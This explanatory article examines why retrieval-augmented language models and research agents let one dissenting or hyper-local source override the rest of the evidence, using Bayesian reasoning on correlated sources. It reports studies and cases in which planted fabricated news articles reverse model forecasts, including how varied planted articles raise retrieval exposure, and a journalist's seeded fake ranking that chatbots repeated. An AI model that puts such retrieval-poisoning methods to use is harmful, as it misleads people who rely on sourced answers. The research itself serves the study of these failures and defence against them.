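# Why one dissenting source can override the rest of the evidence in a language model's conclusion

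## How a language model draws one conclusion from many documents

Chatbots and search engines now answer many questions by fetching documents from the web and having a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more, write one reply. The documents often disagree, and sometimes the reply follows one of them over the others without good reason. For example, it may follow a lone article that contradicts the rest, or use an account of one town to answer a question about a whole country. Researchers have studied this failure mostly by planting false documents they created. They have also found the opposite failure, in which a model ignores a lone source that should have changed its answer.

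In *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran web searches on 1,814 questions and kept about ten pages for each. The pages contradicted one another on 57.2% of the questions, a high share partly because the researchers had picked questions likely to divide opinion. Their worked example asks whether you should avoid dairy when you have a cold. One page supports yes, on the ground that casein, a protein in cow's milk, can increase mucus. Two pages support no, and one of them is a study of milk and mucus in volunteers exposed to a cold virus.

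Suppose that nine pages in a set of ten support no and only the casein page supports yes. A sound reply would say that milk is fine and perhaps add that some people believe otherwise. A faulty reply says that it is best to skip milk, explains casein fluently with a link to the one page, and mentions the other nine in half a sentence or not at all. Every sentence in the faulty reply can have a real source, and someone who sees only the reply cannot tell that it misrepresents the balance of the evidence.

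The casein page is a dissenting report, a document whose claim goes against what the other available evidence supports. If it were a school nurse's notes on her pupils last winter, it would also be a hyper-local report, a document about one place, case or moment that is used to answer a broader question. Override happens when a conclusion moves further toward a dissenting report than the report's evidential weight justifies. That weight depends on how reliable and relevant the report is and whether its errors are independent of those in the other documents. Counting the documents on each side is not enough, because one careful trial can rightly outweigh nine pages of repeated folklore.

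The evidence against the dissenting source also matters. In the dairy case, nine documents contradict the report. Elsewhere, the other documents don't address the point, or the only opposition is what the model learned in training. Experimenters have tested all three situations, and a result from one does not carry over to another.

### From the search to the answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents that a search has fetched and placed in its input. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) contrasts this with relying only on what the model learned in training.

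Where the system has its own document collection, the work starts before anyone asks a question. A program cuts every document into passages, either at a fixed length or at sentence boundaries. A second, smaller model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, it gets a vector too, and the system fetches the passages whose vectors lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *p*:

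cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The formula uses only the question and that one passage, so neither the author's track record nor agreement with other sources affects the passage's score.

Many systems add a reranker, another model that sorts the fetched passages again and keeps the best few. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a set-up in which the program then joins the remaining passages end to end and gives them to the language model along with the question. The language model never receives the full documents. The dairy pages would total roughly 20,000 words at the average length in Yuan and colleagues' collection, and most of that text would be dropped at this stage. The results paragraph of a trial on "rhinovirus-2" may be dropped because it shares much less wording with the question than a popular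 article on drinking milk with a cold does.

The model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the whole input and everything written so far. If the system requires a rationale (the reasons for the conclusion), the model writes it the same way.

No step in this sequence computes how much each source should count. The search and the reranker score relevance, but in the usual design those scores are not used after the list has been cut. Inside the model, a mechanism called attention uses numerical weights to determine how strongly each token draws on the others. A trained model attends to some tokens far more than to others, and it may well have learned to discount forum posts, so Yuan and colleagues go too far when they argue that attention layers treat all tokens equally. They are right, however, that these layers have "no built-in mechanism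 for source differentiation". Any discounting is a by-product of training, spread over a great many token-to-token weights, and nobody can read from them a single weight for a given source. The model generates a phrase like "most sources agree" in the same way as the rest of its rationale. The phrase may be accurate, but it isn't based on a count unless the system has a separate step for counting.

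### Systems that search repeatedly

A research agent is a system in which a model searches, reads and plans over many steps before writing a report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds each prompt, calls the search tools and tracks progress. Standard retrieval-augmented generation follows a fixed sequence of steps. Research agents, as *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes them, instead break the question into smaller ones, fetch evidence for each, keep a working memory, and write the answer from what they have gathered.

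The intermediate notes matter most here. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) describes a system in which a planning agent drafts a research plan, and a search agent turns it into a query and answers that query. The query and answer go into a shared record. The planner rereads the record and revises the plan if necessary, and the loop repeats. At the end, a report writer receives the plan and the record and writes the whole report in one pass. *IterSynth* (2026) instead has one role choose the next search and another incorporate each new finding into a running summary.

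In both designs, a disagreement between pages can affect the conclusion only if the summary includes it. If the summary reduces nine agreeing pages to one line and gives the dissenting tenth page its own line, each side looks like a single source in the final step.

Agents researching a question also read only a small fraction of the available pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about future events, with a frozen collection of about 10,100 web pages for each question. A typical agent looked at 50 to 300 search snippets and read 5 to 20 pages in full, or at most about one in 500 of the pages in the collection.

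A figure in a research agent's finished report may not match the underlying source. In *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025), Evans checked an agent's claim that iPhones had 69% of the Japanese smartphone market and Android 31%. One of the claim's two sources led back to a survey firm, Kantar, whose numbers were nearly the reverse, with Android at 63%. This case does not show a dissenting source overriding the others.

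### What the model already knew

A model also uses trained-in knowledge, which it learned in training rather than from the documents in its input. For some years, most research on conflicting evidence studied conflicts between this knowledge and the input, usually a single document. The early findings, which Wu, Wu and Zou recount in *ClashEval* (2024), disagreed. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models strongly favored their trained-in knowledge, even when the experimenters had swapped the facts in the text. Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models could strongly favor either source, depending on how the text framed the matter.

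*ClashEval* measured the conflict between a model's memory and a document it is given. It asked each model 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names. Each model answered every question *q* once from memory, written *r*(*q*), and once with a document *c*, written *r*(*q*|*c*). The study then altered the documents by degrees. A dose could shrink to a tenth or grow tenfold, and the name Bob Green could become Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

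When the model's remembered answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The paper's headline figure of over 60% applies to only two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and all six are now long out of date. Models adopted an altered answer less often when it was further from the truth or when they had given their own answer a higher probability beforehand.

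The same models also followed the document 79% to 90% of the time when it was right and their memory was wrong, which is the purpose of fetching documents. The adoption rates for wrong documents are therefore not a simple measure of gullibility. Wu and colleagues tested both directions because a model could get a perfect score on rejecting bad documents by ignoring every document.

Their main experiment sets one altered document against the model's memory, so neither side has a majority. In a side test, they gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents per question, and the models followed the altered document less often. Overall accuracy also fell, and more answers matched neither the document nor the memory. The experimenters chose the extra documents for similarity and didn't write them to contradict the altered one, so the test is weak evidence of how models treat a document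 that several others contradict.

### Glue, rocks and the search answers of 2024

The problem became public in May 2024, shortly after Google announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, which are written answers above its search results. One answer recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Morris (2024), in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, reported that the advice seemed to come, almost word for word, from a joke posted on the forum site Reddit eleven years earlier. Google replied that such examples came from very uncommon queries.

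Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, gives a different explanation for another notorious answer. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost nobody had written seriously about it. But a satirical piece on the subject had ended up on the website of a geological software provider, and the system used it.

These answers are poor examples of one bad source overriding many good ones, though people often cite them that way. Almost no sources contradicted the rocks page. Few cooks have published a warning against glue, so there was little to contradict that suggestion beyond whatever the model had learned about glue. A third error that Morris described seems to have come from partial reading. According to Google's answer, Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2005. The university's page listed alumni who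 shared names with presidents, but the answer left out the part that explained this.

Google responded by restricting satire and user-written content, among other changes. Accuracy has since risen, at least on simple questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the start-up Oumi on 4,326 searches, in which AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one settled answer each, so the test hardly measures how AI Overviews weigh sources that disagree.

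Topics that no other source covers are still easy to exploit. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (Namibian Sun) that Google's products and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within a day, but Claude was not.

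### Conflict among the documents

Some researchers studied disagreement among documents as early as 2022, but the subject grew once products began to feed whole sets of search results to a model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built 500 questions with deliberately uneven support. One question is about Michael Jordan's year of birth. Some of its documents concern the basketball player, born in 1963, another concerns a professor of the same name, born in 1956, and the researchers altered a further document to give 1998. A correct answer includes 1956, though only one document supports it, and leaves out 1998, so a model can't simply follow the majority or accept every source. The strongest standard set-up got only 32.6% of the questions fully right, and scores fell as the support became more uneven.

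Yuan and colleagues' collection of real web pages comes closer to ordinary use. The models they tested often merged several viewpoints into one dominant answer. The best model scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 at grouping the pages by viewpoint, while human volunteers scored 0.69. But the scores measure only which viewpoints a model recovered, not whether the dominant answer was supported by the most pages or by just one.

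### A behaviour without a settled name

Several papers name parts of this behaviour. Wu and colleagues use "context bias" for cases where a model remembers the correct answer but follows a wrong document instead. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) uses its title phrase for cases where models acting as judges give a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, even though their instructions let them report a conflict. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, use "rumour overweighting" and "recency bias". None of these terms covers cases where a model applies a true report about one place to a whole country.

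Nobody appears to have measured how often a real contrarian or hyper-local report overrides a body of real opposing documents. In the closest study, Karkar and Chopra gave four models up to ten real news snippets per forecasting question and compared the answers with those the models gave without them. One model at first answered correctly, with 0.85 confidence, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it switched to yes with 0.65 confidence. In that case, several headlines agreed with each other and contradicted the model's own expectation rather than other documents.

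Liptay and colleagues describe an agent that put the chance of a long strike at Nigerian universities at 72%. The agent listed as its primary evidence a union president's statement that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would still meet to decide. Negotiators had already made progress on five of seven demands, and no qualifying strike followed. The quotation was not the only evidence for a strike, because the union had publicly announced the same sequence of escalation.

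The same agents also err in the other direction. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, from FutureSearch, where Liptay and colleagues work, describes an agent that gave 95% odds that the European Union would amend its Iran sanctions again before the end of 2025. The agent noted that a comprehensive package in September might have removed the need, but set this aside because amendments had come every two or three months all year. No further amendment came. The author's impression from reading failed forecasts is that this error is more common than the reverse, but the article gives no count.

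## When one dissenting report should change the conclusion

An answer that follows a lone source may be right to do so. To call it an override, one needs a standard for how far that source should have moved the conclusion. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The formula is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the odds form, which *Bayes' rule*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, also uses, you multiply the odds you started with by a likelihood ratio:

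odds after the report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Health sites would probably warn people against drinking milk during a cold whether or not it did any harm, so the casein page in the dairy example has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind. By contrast, a trial might have a 90% chance of finding no extra mucus if milk were harmless, and a 30% chance if it weren't. That result would favor "harmless" by 3 to 1.

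It is easy to confuse the chance that a false claim would attract a certain report with the chance that the claim is false given that report. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, 57% of the people who died in 2000 were senior citizens, but the probability that a senior citizen died that year was much lower.

By this standard, override is a matter of degree. Suppose a model gives a claim a 98% probability, or odds of 49 to 1, and drops to 30% after reading one dissenting report. It has treated the report as about 114 times as likely to appear if the claim is false than if it is true. The drop is correct if that ratio is right. If the ratio should have been only 20, the model should have stopped at 49 to 20, or 71%, and still favored the claim. A test that records only whether the model switched sides gives the same result in both cases.

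### Ten reports against one

Start from even odds on some claim. Ten reports each favor it by 3 to 1, and one dissenting report favors its denial by 20 to 1. If the ten are independent, meaning that their errors have no shared origin, their ratios multiply:

odds for the claim = 3¹⁰ / 20 = 59,049 / 20 ≈ 2,950 to 1

Now suppose that nine of the ten copied the other one. The copies add nothing, which leaves a single report at 3 to 1:

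odds for the claim = 3 / 20, a probability of about 13%

A reader counts ten reports against one whether the ten are independent or copies, but the dissenting report should change the conclusion only if they are copies. Three independent origins among the ten would be enough to keep the claim ahead, at 27 to 20, but two would not.

Most real collections fall somewhere between these extremes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for *k* reports whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of *ρ* with one another. Such reports are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. For the ten reports above, the formula gives roughly these odds:

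| Correlation between errors | Independent reports the ten are worth | Odds for the claim after counting the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,950 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | about even |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 to 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 6.7 |

Even a modest correlation between the majority's reports removes most of their weight, and adding more articles of the same kind doesn't restore it. The reports never count as more than 1/*ρ* independent ones, however large *k* becomes. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand articles count as a little over three independent ones.

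The formula is only approximate for reports that answer yes or no. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for a source that issues three agreeing reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27. Both exact values are above 1, so the common remedy of counting each source once discards some evidence.

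*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) says you may multiply the odds from two sources if both give well-calibrated probabilities, both start from the same prior odds, and their evidence is independent once you fix whether the claim is true. If two such sources start from even odds and each put a claim at 80%, together they justify 94%. If both have only read the same study, the combined probability stays at 80%.

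A bad formula for combining evidence can let one dissenting source override the rest, even without a language model. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised on infections, totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, capped each total at 1, and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's developers, describes a case in which eight or nine supporting rules brought the first total to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that many of the program's rules required. Around 1977 the developers changed the formula, and the same evidence gave 0.99. The old formula failed because further support added little once the total neared 1, while one objection still counted in full. A research agent that condenses nine agreeing pages into one line of notes limits their support in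 a similar way.

### The argument from numbers

People usually skip the arithmetic and reason that most sources agree, so one should believe them. Spelled out, the argument has several premises:

1. Most of the sources found support the claim.
2. The search did not favor one side, so these sources resemble the ones it missed.
3. Each source is more likely to support the claim if the claim is true than if it is false.
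4. The sources' errors are at least partly independent.
5. No source on the other side is strong enough to outweigh the majority.
6. Therefore the claim is probably true.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how strong the argument for trusting a majority can be. His jury theorem assumes that every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the jurors' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 jurors is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

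Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar misleads them all. Considering only cases with the same witness evidence restores independence. But in the cases with a convincing liar, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. If one trial in five has such a witness, adding jurors moves the majority's accuracy toward 80%, not 100%. Reporters who all work from one press release have the same problem, even if each writes alone.

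The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised the objection from shared origin in a paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the fact that the guru believes it, and *Y* the fact that a follower does. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

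The second bracket measures what the follower's belief adds. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, whether *H* is true or false, so the bracket equals 1 and the follower's belief adds nothing. The same is true of someone who adopts only 40% of the guru's beliefs, provided they are no more likely to adopt a true belief than a false one.

A second source adds weight if it is less likely to agree when the claim is false than when it is true. Goldman describes two ways this can happen: the second person may have a separate route to the facts, such as their own experiment, or they may examine the first person's reasons and be ready to reject bad ones. The second way matters a great deal for news. Suppose nine editors each consider a wire story, and each would run it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If they check separately, each adds a factor of 2.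 The original report and the nine reprints then favor the claim by 3 × 2⁹, or 1,536 to 1, which should outweigh a dissenter at 20 to 1 against it. If all nine editors rang the same press officer, their checks should count as one.

Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one when its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

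Some philosophers think Goldman's principle goes too far. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that a dependent opinion can still carry weight. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses a related objection from Lackey, using an exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth while Anna gives a different one. If Chad first considered whether Beth was any good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. This is correct, and Goldman's formula can account for it. When we are unsure how reliable Beth is, a careful Chad is more likely to copy her when she is right than when she is wrong, so the second bracket is above 1. Similarly, a cautious newspaper's decision to run one agency's story is some evidence that the agency is reliable.

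Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. This applies even when nobody has copied anyone. He imagines Dawn, who determines the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people who judge by the strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies one. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, the chance that it is male is about 50%, because the millions are all using one method, which is no more reliable than hers. Ten analysts who run the same calculation on the same faulty dataset are in a similar position, and a search for copied sentences would not reveal that their conclusions share a source.

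Tracing where each source got its information is a better guide than counting outlets, which can mislead models badly. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), the model phi4 accepted 21% of claims after one report and 90% after three copies from different outlets. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a judging model to trace every cited source to its "evidence root" and to require at least two distinct roots. Even two roots, at 3 to 1 each, would not outweigh the dissenter in the example.

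### When agreement is suspicious

We usually can't be certain that ten reports are independent, and even a small chance that they aren't can greatly weaken their combined support. Suppose each report is right 75% of the time, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1, and there is a 1% chance that all ten are versions of a single report. Ten independent reports would all support a false claim about once in a million times. Ten copies would do so whenever the original was wrong, which is one time in four. So if the claim is false, unanimous support almost certainly came from copying. With the possibility of copying included, the ten reports favor the claim by only about 25 to 1, instead of 59,049 to 1. Counting the dissenter reduces the odds to about 1.3 to 1.

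The drop is so steep partly because these reports are only moderately accurate. If each were right 99% of the time, the odds would favor the claim by about 450 to 1, even with the same 1% chance of copying.

Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, applies similar reasoning to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law. If its judges voted unanimously to convict, the defendant went free. Dewan supposes that a ruler may sometimes force all the judges to convict regardless of guilt, so a single dissenting vote shows that they weren't forced. If ten judges are each right 75% of the time and the chance of force is 1%, his formula shows that a nine-to-one vote to convict favors guilt by 6,561 to 1, while a unanimous vote favors it by less than 7 to 1.

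A lone dissenter can therefore be a reason to trust the majority. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén makes the related argument that, for a layperson, a scientific consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence than unanimity. One such consensus is on human-caused warming, which about 97% of climate scientists endorse. The inference is weaker on the open web, because anyone can post a contrary article alongside a hundred copied ones, and its existence doesn't show that the people who posted the copies were free to disagree.

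### Breaking news, one town and a dissenter with an explanation

Suppose you search for the name of a country's health minister. Two hundred articles from the past year name the same woman, and one from this morning reports that she has resigned. The older articles show only that she was in office before. They would exist whether or not she resigned today, so their likelihood ratio on that point is 1, and they don't count against the new report.

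The base rate, or how often ministers resign in general, weighs against the new report. Say the chance on a given day is 1 in 1,000. A careful outlet might report the news on 90% of the days when a minister really resigned, and wrongly announce a resignation on one other day in 100,000. Its report is then 90,000 times as likely if the minister has resigned as if she hasn't, which makes the odds 90 to 1 that she has gone. An anonymous account that reports just as many real resignations, but wrongly announces one on one other day in a hundred, has a ratio of only 90, which leaves the odds at about 11 to 1 that she is still in office. If 99% of real resignations would reach other outlets by evening, and none has mentioned this one, the odds fall to roughly even for the careful outlet's report too.

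A hyper-local report can be accurate but too narrow in scope to settle a national question. Suppose a national survey of 2,000 pharmacies finds that 20% are short of a certain drug, and a newspaper reports that all four pharmacies in one town have run out. Both can be accurate. Tammet and colleagues' formula for averaging over different cases gives the national rate as the average of the local rates, each weighted by its share of the country's pharmacies. In a country with 20,000 pharmacies, this town's share is 0.02%. Concluding from the town's shortage that most of the country's pharmacies have run out is a scope mismatch, because it uses evidence about one town to answer a question about the whole country.

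A large country will contain some town with four empty pharmacies whether the national rate is 20% or 60%, and the local paper will write about it either way, so the report doesn't help show which rate is right. If a researcher had picked the town at random, the report would carry some weight, but much less than the survey. Letting it decide the answer is base-rate neglect, the mistake of letting vivid details outweigh the general rate. Checking the newspaper's facts would not prevent the error, because the facts are right. How much the report should count also depends on the question. One town is enough to refute the claim that the shortage is over everywhere, and for a reader who lives there, the local report is the better source.

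A dissenting report is hardest to judge when it explains why the others are wrong. In a hypothetical case modeled on Evans's check of the Japanese smartphone figures, ten articles give iPhones 69% of the market, but an eleventh article traces the number to the survey firm and finds nearly the opposite in its tables. The eleventh article gives both a contrary figure and a reason to think the other ten share one mistake. The earlier calculation assumed a 1% chance that all ten reports were copies. Even if the dissenter's explanation only raises that chance to 50%, the odds move from slightly in favor of the claim to about 6 to 1 against it.

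But someone who writes a worthless article can also explain why the other articles disagree, often by alleging that their writers are corrupt or afraid, and could do so whatever the truth was. An explanation deserves weight to the extent that it would have been harder to give if it were false. A link to a published table that contradicts the other articles therefore deserves much more weight than a general accusation, which anyone can make.

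### False balance and other neighboring faults

False balance means presenting two sides as more equal than the evidence shows. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, describes a study by Koehler in which participants saw counts of expert opinion on economic issues. On one issue, 93 experts agreed with a conclusion, 2 disagreed and 5 were uncertain. On another, 38 agreed, 36 disagreed and 27 were uncertain. When participants also read a comment from one expert on each side, they found it much harder to tell lopsided splits from even ones, although they could see the counts.

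False balance concerns how a text presents the two sides, while override concerns its conclusion. A reply can give milk's critics half the space and still conclude, correctly, that milk is fine with a cold. The faulty dairy reply that tells people to skip milk hardly mentions the other side, so it contains an override but no false balance. The faults overlap when equal space leads a reader or a model to conclude that both sides of a nearly settled question are equally likely to be right. That conclusion has moved too far toward the dissenter's view without fully adopting it.

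Google's answer about eating rocks is a different kind of case because it relied on the only source available, a satirical page. Bayes' rule still applies, since the prior odds that people should eat rocks should have been extremely low. But with no other documents to compare, the system needed to discount the page on its own merits or decline to answer.

A model may also defer to its user. Someone who writes "I've heard that milk makes colds worse" has given very little evidence, yet a model without a firm view may agree and cite the casein page in support. The reply then looks as if that page overrode the other sources, although the page may not have affected the conclusion. An experimenter can separate the user's influence from the page's by keeping the documents fixed and changing only the opinion the user expresses.

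## Forecasts reversed by a single news article

A forecast is a convenient conclusion for measuring the influence of one document. It is a number, so an experimenter can ask for it with and without the document and see how far it moves. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, did this with planted news articles, on 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets. (A prediction market is a site where people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.)

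In a typical stock question, the model predicts how much Disney's share price will change over the next five days. In the prediction-market questions, it estimates how likely an event in sports, politics or the economy is. All the questions concern 2026, which the models had not learned about in training. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered both kinds of question, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered only the stock questions.

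### One article among five passages

Each system first made a forecast from genuine news of the previous two weeks. Zhang and Stadie then asked for a new forecast based on a planted article followed by four genuine ones. They had decided beforehand which direction each planted article would support. The prompt presented the passages as "most relevant first", so the planted article appeared to be the most relevant. The prompt also included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically.

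Their main measure is the reversal rate, the share of conclusions opposed to a document that switch to its side once the experimenters add it. If *y*₀ is the first forecast and *y*₁ the second, then

reversal rate = P(*y*₁ agrees with the article | *y*₀ opposes it)

A stock forecast agrees with the article if both point the same way, up or down, and a yes-or-no forecast agrees if it falls on the side of 50% that the article supports. Suppose 60 of 100 first forecasts already agree with the article. The rate counts only the other 40, so if 32 of those switch, the rate is 80%.

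On the stock questions, the three models tested in every experiment together reversed 82% of the forecasts that the article opposed. Grok 4.20 reversed 97% and Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75%. On the prediction-market questions, the rate was 74%, and the four models were within four points of one another. Rates there varied more by subject than by model, at 88% for politics, 83% for economics and 51% for sports. The sports rate may be lower because a single piece of team news rarely decides a match, whereas a candidate's withdrawal can settle a political question.

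In the Disney example, a system that averages eight forecasts predicted a gain of 1.4%. One of the eight rationales cited revenue growth and a record opening for *Toy Story 5*. After the system's search returned a planted article about a surprise $2.5 billion fine, the average forecast changed to a loss of 2.4%. A rationale still mentioned the good news about the film, but the model gave more weight to the fine and several smaller risks.

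On 83 stock questions, the first forecast opposed the article and was large enough for someone to act on, which for a single stock meant at least 1.5% over five days. One article reversed 76% of those forecasts, so trivial reversals, such as a change from a 0.1% gain to a 0.1% loss, don't explain the result.

The effect was weaker over longer periods, as it should be if the news is about a passing shock. In a separate set of questions on 37 stocks, the article reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts it opposed and 54% of the thirty-day ones.

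The planted article hardly changed the average accuracy of the stock forecasts, which had the right direction 48% of the time without it and 52% with it. But when the article pointed in the direction the stock later moved, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. The articles were right about half the time, so the gains and losses canceled out and the effect didn't show in the system's overall record.

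### What the controls rule out

Models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different forecast on a second run. To measure this effect, Zhang and Stadie ran the stock questions twice without the planted article. Of the forecasts that opposed the article's direction in the first run, 17% switched in the second. Random variation therefore accounts for a small part of the 82%.

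In another set of runs, the researchers added the article to the news archive and let the system's own search find or miss it. When the search missed it, 5% of the opposed prediction-market forecasts reversed. For stocks, 20% reversed after a miss by the search method that found the article most often. These runs show that the reversals were not simply due to forecasts being unstable under the attack set-up. The comparison is not quite random, because the search misses the article more often on some questions than on others.

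Zhang and Stadie also tested whether any new document at the top of the list would have the same effect. They put a genuine article there, from the same period, that the system had not retrieved. A genuine article has no assigned direction, so they could not calculate a reversal rate for it. Instead, they counted changed decisions, where a stock decision is "up", "down" or "too small to act on". The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions, compared with 64% for the planted one. On the prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%.

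They attribute about a third of the effect to the presence of a new document and the rest to the invented claim. The document's share may be smaller, because when they re-ran a system on 100 of the stock questions with nothing added, 18% of decisions still changed, not far below 22%.

The planted articles reported dramatic events that bore directly on the question, while the genuine articles in this control were ordinary news that the search had left out. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine might have moved the Disney forecast just as far, so the control doesn't show that models are especially influenced by false news.

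Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a similar experiment at about the same time with small open models and 500 questions. One planted article flipped 56% of the forecasts that had been on the opposite side of 50% from the article, but the average probability moved by only 13 percentage points. The forecaster's average answer had been 49%, so a small change was enough to flip many of its forecasts. Simply re-running the forecasts flipped 12%. Five articles that gave both sides equal weight flipped 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50%, so part of the 56% probably comes from reading more news on the topic, whatever its slant. In a version with five planted articles, it made no difference whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

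### Finding the article and following it

A planted article can change a forecast only if the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie call the share of runs in which the article reaches the model its exposure. What the model does after reading it is a separate matter, its influence. Together they give the reversal rate that a user of the whole system would face:

overall reversal rate ≈ exposure × rate when read + (1 − exposure) × rate when not read

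Systems that search once usually missed the article. On the stock questions, four of the five search methods found it in 2% to 4% of runs, and the fifth found it in 15%. The fifth method combines vector search with exact-word matching and then reranks the results, which favors an article about the exact company and event in question.

The two larger systems in the study search far more widely. One is a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, which was developed by the investment firm Bridgewater, and it uses ten agents that each run up to six searches. The other is a copy of a system from xAI, the developer of Grok, and it makes eight separate forecasts with up to six searches each. On the same 60 stock questions, a single search found the planted article in 17% of runs, the AIA Forecaster in 88% and the Grok system in 90%.

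Running several independent searches accounts for much of the difference. If one search finds the article 17% of the time, at least one of ten independent searches will find it 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%, of the time. Repeating the same query would not help, since it would return much the same list. But agents that word their queries differently look for earnings, competitors, recent price moves and the wider economy, and the article only has to match one of these queries.

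Zhang and Stadie got the same effect by varying the articles instead of the queries. Four articles telling the same invented story from different angles raised the exposure of a single search from 25% to 59%, while four from the same angle left it at 25%.

Their archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and a planted article would have more competition on the open web. But Lu and Zhang used an archive of 17.4 million articles. Their system's search ran six queries, kept the top 20 results, and still retrieved the planted articles 84% of the time.

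Even so, there is good reason to search widely. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested their original system on 64 prediction markets that had not yet closed when it made its forecasts. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average error was 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

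The table gives the results when each system relied on its own search. "Found" is the share of runs in which the search returned the planted article, and "reversed" is the overall reversal rate.

| Questions | Single search: found | Reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | Reversed | Grok system: found | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
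| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economics | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster have the same overall reversal rate, but for different reasons. So many stock forecasts change by chance that more than half of the single search's reversals come from runs in which the model never received the article, while nearly all of the AIA Forecaster's come from runs in which the model received it. The difference is clearer in politics, because chance reversals are rare on prediction-market questions. The AIA Forecaster's rate there is twice that of the single search.

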